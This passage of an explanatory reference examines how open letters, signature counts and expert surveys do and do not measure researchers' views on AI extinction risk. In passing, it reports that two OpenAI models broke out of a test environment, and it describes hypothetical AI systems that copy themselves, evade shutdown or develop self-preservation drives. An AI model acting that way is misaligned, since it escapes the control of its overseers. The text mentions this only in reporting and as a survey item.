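Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but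 "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Some signed to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, some to get regulators to act, and others to get the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, unemployment and the concentration of power. A few seriously worried about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity. The two students wrote in a summary for Communications of the ACM that the only belief these signatories all shared was that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI in an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous way.

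The signature formula assumes that everyone who signs a text agrees with it, but Vardi signed without agreeing. A fuller formula would also count people who hear about the text and sign it despite disagreeing. Because some people do this, even a fully verified list of signatures doesn't establish a minimum number of people who agree with the text. For the pause letter, the interviews support little more than a minimum number who held the much weaker view that AI was moving too fast.

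The size of the second group is unknown. Thirty-seven volunteers can't represent tens of thousands of signers, and people with mixed feelings may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The sample also came from the earliest signers, many of whom the institute had sought out. People who found the letter on their own may have believed more of it.

Refusing to sign is just as hard to interpret. The blogger thezvi recounted in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, praised the letter as a step in the right direction but didn't sign because it didn't go far enough. Anyone who assumed that non-signers were sceptics would have grouped him with LeCun.

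### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the statement discussed at the start of this reference, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is the only one of the four AI statements in this section whose signers agreed to a sentence about extinction. Because it makes only one claim, nobody could have signed it to support a different one, so its signatures are better evidence of views on extinction risk than those on the pause letter. A signer might still have cared mainly about publicity.

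Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signers when the statement was released. The organisers accepted names through an online form but published only those of people they considered sufficiently notable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that the organisers verified signers by email or personal contact. This procedure is stricter than the one that let through a fake signature from Xi Jinping. The press release also mentions that Meta's leaders had not signed.

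The published list divides the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Altman, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears in the first. These labels help a reader pick out the scientists, but the list can't show what share of notable AI scientists agreed with the statement, because nobody knows how many there were or how many of them the organisers contacted. It gives only a minimum number of people who agreed. The signers include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, so after May 2023 nobody could reasonably maintain that only outsiders took extinction seriously.

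The organisers' purpose also affects s. According to the Center for AI Safety, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared this concern. That means everyone knows the concern is widespread and knows that others know it too. If the plan works, each prominent name makes it easier for the next person to sign. The list can then grow quickly without anyone becoming more worried, because people who already agreed become willing to say so.

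The press release and Fortune both gave even this short sentence a stronger meaning. The release's headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune wrote of threats to survival "on par with" nuclear war and pandemics. The signers had compared priorities without saying that the dangers were equally large. A person can want governments to work on both a 1% risk and a 10% risk.

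### A ban on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement is a policy proposal, and extinction appears only in an introduction to it, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete and includes the loss of freedom and dignity.

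Anyone could sign the statement. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports four more Nobel laureates, dozens of professors, several former members of Congress and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That is very likely true and matters in politics, but the signatures of non-experts such as Prince Harry are not evidence of what experts believe.

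The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the first day in its newsletter, and its website later showed 134,015, or about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The institute's rules for open letters include email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It calls signers "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public. People could also sign through the campaign site Eko. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, the forum user plex (2025) guessed that signatures from Eko went through fewer checks and still counted towards the total.

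The statement's signers made scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban but didn't specify which scientists would have to agree, how many, or how anyone would find out. Two signers could therefore disagree about whether the condition had been met.

### Pacing the Frontier

Of the signed lists, Pacing the Frontier (2026) comes closest to having a denominator. It was published in July 2026 for employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced systems. The signers ask the American government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI research once AI systems do much of it. Their reason is a "real risk" that progress will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the systems it produces. The statement gives no probability for this risk and doesn't mention extinction.

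*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the list had 1,134 names on 28 July. A copy saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, divides them into 867 public names and 267 anonymous entries. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison, and 1,386 by mid-September. Three quarters of the growth after the launch came in the first five days. We would expect this if news of the statement quickly reached most of the people inclined to sign it, and it isn't evidence that opinion changed in those days. Such lists also seldom shrink, since few people ask to have their names removed when they change their minds.

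The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn, and thezvi published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for company names, which gave slightly higher figures than the saved list used in the table.

| Company | Signers, 28 July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers as a share of staff |
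|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | 1.9%, but see below |

The first two rows give rough floors. LinkedIn profiles can include people who have left and omit people who never joined the site, so the second decimal place is meaningless. The Google figure divides signers from the whole company by the headcount of its AI laboratory alone, so it isn't a floor. Google employs well over 100,000 people, which puts the company-wide floor below 0.2%. Trask's combined figure of 4% for the three companies has the same problem.

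The threefold difference between the first two rows could arise even if Anthropic's staff were no more worried than OpenAI's. If 80% of the staff at each company agreed with the statement, a × s would be 0.12 at Anthropic and 0.04 at OpenAI. That difference could easily arise if the organisers knew more people at Anthropic. Signing may also have been more comfortable there because Amodei and several other founders signed.

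The floors also describe employees in general. The saved list includes research scientists and heads of safety, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. If so, the floor among leading researchers is higher than those in the table, but nobody has published the list of leading researchers needed to calculate it.

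Nearly a quarter of the signatures at the launch were anonymous. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes all the signers as verified, but outsiders can't check the anonymous ones, so a cautious reader would base the floor on the 867 public names. The anonymous signatures also suggest that many people who agreed saw a risk in signing openly, and some of their colleagues with the same views probably didn't sign at all.

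Adding this list to the earlier ones to get a total would count some people more than once. At least seven of the first twenty people on the September list, including Amodei, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Two of the seven, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, signed the 2023 statement as professors at Berkeley and the September one as vice-presidents at Meta and Google.

The signers asked for the means to slow AI down in case that became necessary, but journalists quickly reported it as a stronger request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause".

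Wildeford's summary doesn't fit everyone either. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. All three could sign honestly because each wanted the tools to exist.

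Consensus requires agreement by a large majority, and the highest floor in the table is under 10%. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described America's AI architects as "converging on a chilling consensus", and the head of a watchdog group told Nolan that the consensus was strong. They may be right, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere other than the table.

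### What soft wording costs

Thezvi, who supports the statement and would have gone further, gave three reasons why its wording attracted so many people. It separated preparing to intervene from intervening now. It used the word "pacing", which fewer people oppose than "pause" or "shutdown". And it left out the full extent of the existential danger, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of it. Thezvi thought that a stronger text would have lost signers, and that the organisers had got about the best wording they could. According to a news report reproduced by techyes, the Center for AI Safety likewise trimmed its 2023 statement to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible.

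Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless its development stops. He went through Pacing the Frontier clause by clause, welcoming the admission that society might need to buy time but objecting to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of AI models that sometimes break out of a test environment, as two of OpenAI's had recently done, while signers might mean machines that outcompete and crush the human species. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

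This is hard to fault as political advice, since a government can build the tools without knowing which risk each signer had in mind. But the vagueness makes it much harder to learn what the signers believe, and a short text need not be vague. The pause letter was long and specific, yet people signed it while rejecting much of it. A single sentence containing a number would be shorter than any of these statements and far more informative, but it would get fewer signatures.

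The hundred invented researchers from the start of this reference show how large the trade-off can be. Their estimates of extinction risk range from 0% to 90%, with a mean of 10.5%. Suppose an organiser reaches all of them and everyone who agrees with a statement signs it.

| Statement: the chance of extinction is at least... | Signers | Lowest mean the list allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0.8% |
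| 5% | 55 | 2.75% |
| 10% | 30 | 3% |
| 30% | 15 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5% |

The last column gives the lowest mean that fits each list. If 30 of the hundred people put the chance at 10% or more, the mean must be at least 3%, even if the other 70 all answered zero. The 80 signatures on the weakest statement guarantee a mean of only 0.8%, while the five on the strongest guarantee 4.5%. An organiser who wants an impressive list would choose the weakest statement. It is also the right choice for showing that concern is widespread, because the 95 people who didn't sign the strongest statement might see no risk at all.

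None of the real statements contains a number, so no quantity of signatures on them would raise the lowest possible mean above zero.

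## Who counts as an expert on AI extinction risk?

Estimates of AI extinction risk from surveys and forecasting panels depend heavily on who takes part. The median was 0.38% among skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament, and about 50% among the audience of a 2026 book talk before the talk began.

No profession trains people to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. A good estimate would draw on knowledge of how fast AI will improve, whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, how hard it is to wipe out a species spread over the whole planet, and what governments would do in the meantime. Turning that knowledge into a probability is a separate skill. Each group that researchers have surveyed has part of this expertise.

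Authors at the main machine-learning conferences know how current systems work. Survey organisers can take their names from the published proceedings, so nobody is selected for being worried about extinction. But most of these authors work on narrow technical problems, and many have never looked closely at the arguments about extinction risk. Staff at frontier AI companies see unreleased models and follow progress first-hand. However, people who think the work is reckless, or that advanced AI is a fantasy, are less likely to choose jobs there.

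AI safety specialists have spent the most time studying whether people can keep control of AI, but many of them took up the subject because it worried them. Scholars of pandemics and nuclear war know more than AI researchers about how hard it is to kill everyone, though they too chose to study disasters. Superforecasters are the only group chosen for a measured record of accurate forecasts, but those forecasts were about other things, mostly political and economic questions that resolve within a few years.

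### Estimates by group

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The tournament counted any fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

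The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make regular forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel answered questions about catastrophe in its ninth wave, and the institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

Two smaller groups gave much higher figures. The first was surveyed in February 2026, shortly before attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. The second was an audience at Harvard in March, who answered the same questions before and after hearing Nate Soares present the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

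| Group | Date | People | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 29 | The same | 3% |
| ESPAI conference authors | 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 in 2025 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
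| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | As ESPAI, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | In the 40–60% range |

The rows differ in the question asked as well as in who answered it, so the gaps between them don't only reflect differences between groups. Estimates depend heavily on the event in question. In the XPT, AI experts put 3% on extinction but 12% on a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and superforecasters put 0.38% and 2.13% on the same events. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. LEAP's 2% and 10% are the same experts' answers under different assumptions about progress. The Harvard audience had to assume that hardly anyone outside the companies intervenes, which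 removes one of the main reasons for optimism. They also picked from seven ranges, while ESPAI's researchers wrote in a number.

LEAP and the XPT asked about the same catastrophe, but LEAP's answers are conditional on the pace of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's experts on average gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. If the risk in the remaining 49% of cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is about 4% to 8%, which falls between the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. This range is rough because medians don't combine exactly and the odds date from 2025.

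Only 63 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks. This mix may not have affected the results much, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff. But those forecasts were about AI progress and its effects, so the professions could still differ on catastrophe. LEAP's superforecasters were also not always less worried than the experts. They gave a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

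The summit and Harvard figures reflect who attended more than how expertise affects people's estimates. The lowest answer among the 59 summit respondents was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median, so a conference author with typical views would have tied for the least worried person there. At Harvard, only ten of the 89 people described themselves as experts, and half worked outside academia. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who knew little about the topic gave similar estimates before the event to those who knew a lot, so a high estimate from that audience is not a sign of special knowledge.

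### Experts who volunteer to discuss extinction

Only the first two rows of the table compare groups that answered an identical question at the same time. There the experts' median is eight times the superforecasters'. In 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, allowed that the superforecasters might know too little about the topic, or that the experts might be biased towards high estimates. (Karger also recalled the gap on AI as 6% against 1%, but those are the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause.)

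The way the experts joined gives some reason to suspect bias. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on effective altruism's online forum, and many people in that movement regard AI extinction as one of the world's most important problems. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted by readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 42% covers experts in all the tournament's fields, so the share among AI experts could be higher or lower.

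One reader also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suggested that an expert who will spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is probably more open than most to unorthodox beliefs. This is a guess, but the median of such a small group does change when people leave. The tournament median was 3% for all 29 AI experts and 2% for the 21 who also answered the closing survey. Among the superforecasters, it was 0.38% for all 88 and 0.225% for the 78 who answered the closing survey.

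### What do the experts know about the arguments?

Severin Field's 2025 survey is unusual in testing whether experts know the ideas they accept or reject. Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses (roughly 10%). Most of the addresses came from papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rest belonged to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Field was a fellow there, and the fellowship paid for the survey and provided most of the safety researchers in the sample.

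Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short passage.

One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Many arguments for extinction risk depend on it. At least 37% of the experts had heard of it, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well and 16% who knew a little. The other 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence.

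People who knew the safety terms were more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to reject the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and agreement. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation supports this only weakly, because familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

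Much of this weak link may come from a handful of people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and their average scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If these seven were two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and familiarity had nothing to do with concern among the others, a plausible spread of answers would still produce a correlation of about −0.16 across the whole sample. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

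People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, a claim close to instrumental convergence. And 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, an established machine learning technique. Ordinary specialisation explains that gap and part of the unfamiliarity with safety terms. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, so neither group had better all-round knowledge.

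### Company staff and academics

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) counted people as experts if they worked at a frontier company or had published relevant research. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

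This finding is weak evidence about extinction estimates, because the interviewees' most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would amplify every other danger. It also doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers hold this view. Seven interviewees came from literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway cycle in which AI builds ever better AI. Most people who write papers on intelligence explosions already think the idea deserves attention. Eight interviewees came from conference workshops, several on closely related themes, and ten came through contacts and recommendations. The interviewers looked for dissenters and asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, but only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

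The interviews are more informative about why insiders and outsiders differ. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. A former company researcher said this was because people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. If so, insiders have better evidence. But company staff also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, in which case many insiders were convinced before they joined. Universities filter opinion in the opposite direction. One doctoral student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

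The divide isn't absolute. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft worked with professors at Toronto, Oxford and Berkeley on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the interviewees' main concern. But co-authors choose one another, so their collaboration can't show how common the concern is at companies or universities.

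### Does study produce concern?

The link between familiarity and concern in Field's survey has the same two possible explanations as the expertise gradient in climate science. Studying the subject may make people concerned, in which case the specialists' worry is a reason for others to worry. Alternatively, people who are already concerned may be more likely to study the subject, in which case their worry came before their expertise. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are also more likely than average to believe in it, but few people treat that as evidence for astrology.

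A single survey can't settle the matter. Suppose 1,000 students start doctorates in machine learning, and ten years later 100 of them are AI safety specialists. A survey then finds that 50 of the 100 specialists are worried about extinction, compared with 90 of the other 900.

If concern leads to study, 140 students may have been worried from the start. Fifty of them went into safety, along with 50 who weren't worried, and nobody changed their mind. If study leads to concern, perhaps only 100 were worried at the start. The future specialists were a cross-section of the class, so ten of them were worried, and their studies convinced another 40. Both histories end in the same survey result. A survey in the first year would have distinguished them, because 50 of the future specialists were already worried in the first history and only ten in the second.

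The weight the specialists deserve depends on which history is correct. In the first, half of them are worried only because worried students were more likely to join, so their views add nothing to the 14% figure for the whole class. In the second, 40 people changed their minds after a close look, which is informative, though they may have been swayed by worried colleagues as much as by good arguments.

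Someone who spends two years studying the arguments for AI extinction risk, finds them weak and goes back to computer vision will appear in the next survey as a non-specialist. Some people may also just see the world as fragile, which would make them both more worried about AI and more likely to study its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people in the XPT who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons too.

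A few studies have given people arguments and then measured whether they changed their minds. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article about AI. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only about 20 people per passage remained at the end of the survey, so the experiment could have detected only a large shift.

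At the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, the audience's median estimate did rise, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. This is some evidence that hearing the arguments makes newcomers more worried, at least in the short term. But the event had no comparison group, people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, and Soares is a co-author of the study. Before the talk, familiarity with the topic had no significant link with concern. There could still be a link in the wider population, because newcomers who found the book's title absurd probably didn't come.

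The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts read background material, debated and looked for the sources of their disagreement. They forecast the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which included an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median forecast fell from 25% to 20%.

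Eighty hours is probably more than most conference authors will ever spend on the subject, so the result counts against the idea that sceptics just haven't done the reading. By the end, the two groups could also summarise each other's arguments well. But the institute had recruited people who strongly disagreed and left out the undecided, who might have been easier to persuade. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned experts came through referrals from the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The sceptics generally put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI system that could copy itself and evade shutdown.

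The longer XPT had a similar outcome. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either side's views, and that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. We would expect this overestimate if they mostly discuss the subject with people who share their worry.

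If study does produce concern, it probably does so early, before people have settled views. The most useful survey would therefore start with first-year graduate students, before they choose a specialism, and keep questioning all of them for a decade. It would have to follow those who left AI safety as carefully as those who stayed.

Safety fellowships could provide a quicker test. They turn away many applicants, and the people who just missed a place should be about as worried, on average, as those who just got one. If the two groups gave similar estimates of the risk when they applied and the fellows were more worried two years later, the fellowship must have caused the difference, whether through its arguments or through the people they met there. If the fellows were no more worried than the rejected applicants, that would suggest their concern came before the fellowship.

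LEAP already follows the same people over time. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from its first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. It could also repeat the catastrophe questions, which would show whether experts grow more worried as AI improves. This would show much less about how people become specialists, because the panelists are professionals who chose their fields years ago.

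## Do worried researchers answer surveys more often?

People choose whether to answer a survey, just as they choose whether to specialise in AI safety. ESPAI's 5% median comes from the 15% of invited researchers who took part in 2023. If the other 85% were less worried on the whole, that median is too high.

### How ESPAI recruited its respondents

Grace and colleagues started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459 who could have received an invitation.

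The team first tested whether payment raised the response rate. They offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money answered substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. Most of the list got an advance notice, an invitation on 15 October 2023 and four reminders over the next eight days. The survey closed on 24 October. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment worked out at almost $190 an hour.

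The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

Responses came from 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses. AI Impacts defends this rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. So 15% is normal for a survey of this size. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased, because the bias also depends on how much the people who didn't answer differ from those who did.

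### The same median since 2016

Nearly all the respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they assumed that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they read one of three wordings and gave the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median probability of these outcomes was 5% on the first question and 5%, 10% and 5% on the three wordings of the second. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave them at least a 10% chance.

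Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Opinion still shifted between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median can stay at 5% despite such a change because so many people answer in round numbers.

Repeating a survey doesn't reveal a bias that is the same every time. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond in all three rounds, the results would match and all be too high. Surveys by other teams are a better check. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 of them (20%) took part. Their median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. The difference may come from who answered or from something else about the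 surveys, but it suggests the steady 5% partly reflects AI Impacts' own methods.

A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, by Michael and colleagues, points the same way. In it, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A larger share of ESPAI's respondents, 41%, gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance when asked about only the next 100 years, although that should be a harder claim to accept. This is weak evidence because only 327 of the 6,323 people in the linguistics survey's target population (5%) took part, so its non-response problem is worse than ESPAI's.

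AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Skipping questions and never starting

Some people start a survey but skip a question or give up halfway, which statisticians call item non-response. Others never start the survey, which they call unit non-response.

Few respondents to the 2023 survey skipped questions. Of the 2,778 people who took part, 2,650 (95%) finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The software showed each person one of three wordings of the extinction question at random, and 2,637 people answered the one they saw. The version about the next 100 years has only 655 answers mainly because most people saw a different wording.

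Katja Grace, who leads the survey, worked out the worst case in the AI Impacts FAQ. If the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. The answer at that percentile is also 5%, so skipped questions didn't produce the 2023 result.

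The argument is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. If the dropouts were all less worried than those who finished, the median for all 738 would be about a third of the way up the recorded answers and could easily be below 5%. The match between the 2022 and 2023 medians is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Unit non-response is a much bigger problem, because 85% of the people invited didn't answer any questions. According to Grace, about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. That implies that in 2023 roughly 490 people (about 3% of those invited) looked at the questions and left, while about 15,200 (82%) never looked at them.

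The 490 may have left because of what they read, although they could see only the first three pages before having to answer something, and extinction is first mentioned on the third. Even if none of them would have given extinction a 10% chance, adding them to the sample would lower an observed share of 40% only to 34%. If there is a large bias, most of it therefore has to come from the 15,200, who could react only to the invitation or to what they already knew about the survey.

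### How much selection would it take?

Call researchers "concerned" if they would give extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, and let p be their true share of everyone invited. Suppose that unconcerned people answer the survey at some rate r and concerned people answer k times as often, at a rate of kr. The concerned respondents then make up krp of the people invited, and the unconcerned respondents make up r(1 − p). Dividing the first by the total removes r:

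Observed share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

For example, suppose that k = 3 and the organisers invite 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 (18%) are concerned. If a third of the concerned researchers answer (66 people) and a ninth of the others do (100 people), the response rate is 15%, as in ESPAI, and 40% of the respondents are concerned, which is more than twice the true share.

The formula can also be turned round to find the true share from an observed share q:

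True share = q / (q + k(1 − q))

The table applies it to two results. The first is the share who gave at least a 10% chance, rounded to 40%, which is near the bottom of ESPAI's range. The second is the 58% who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. In each column, k compares people who gave at least that probability with everyone else.

| How often concerned people answer, compared with others (k) | True share giving at least 10%, if the survey finds 40% | True share giving at least 5%, if the survey finds 58% |
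|---|---|---|
| Half as often (0.5) | 57% | 73% |
| Equally often (1) | 40% | 58% |
| 1.4 times | 32% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 41% |
| Three times | 18% | 32% |
| Five times | 12% | 22% |

The median is 5% only because more than half of the respondents gave 5% or more. A modest bias, with a k of about 1.4, would remove that majority and pull the median below 5%. Grace writes that the survey's findings would need "massive bias" to be misleading. That is right for the claim that many researchers see a serious risk, but not for the 5% median.

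For the median among all researchers invited to be zero, the difference in response rates would have to be larger. At least 64% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above zero, so these people would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to answer as those who gave zero.

All these calculations assume a value for k. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, we can learn very little from the survey. Out of every 100 people invited, 15 answered. If 40% of those 15 were concerned, that is six people. The true share among all 100 could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85 are concerned, to 91%, if all of them are.

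Nobody believes the true figure is at either worst-case bound, and the same arithmetic would undermine surveys that few people question. The 82% agreement in the Doran survey of Earth scientists has worst-case bounds of 25% and 94%, because fewer than a third of those invited answered. A survey answered by fewer than half of the people invited can't prove that a majority of them holds any view, even if the respondents are unanimous. Climate researchers could check their surveys against published papers, but that check doesn't work for AI extinction risk, so the case for ESPAI depends much more on what can be learned about the people who didn't respond.

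### Sceptics who stayed away

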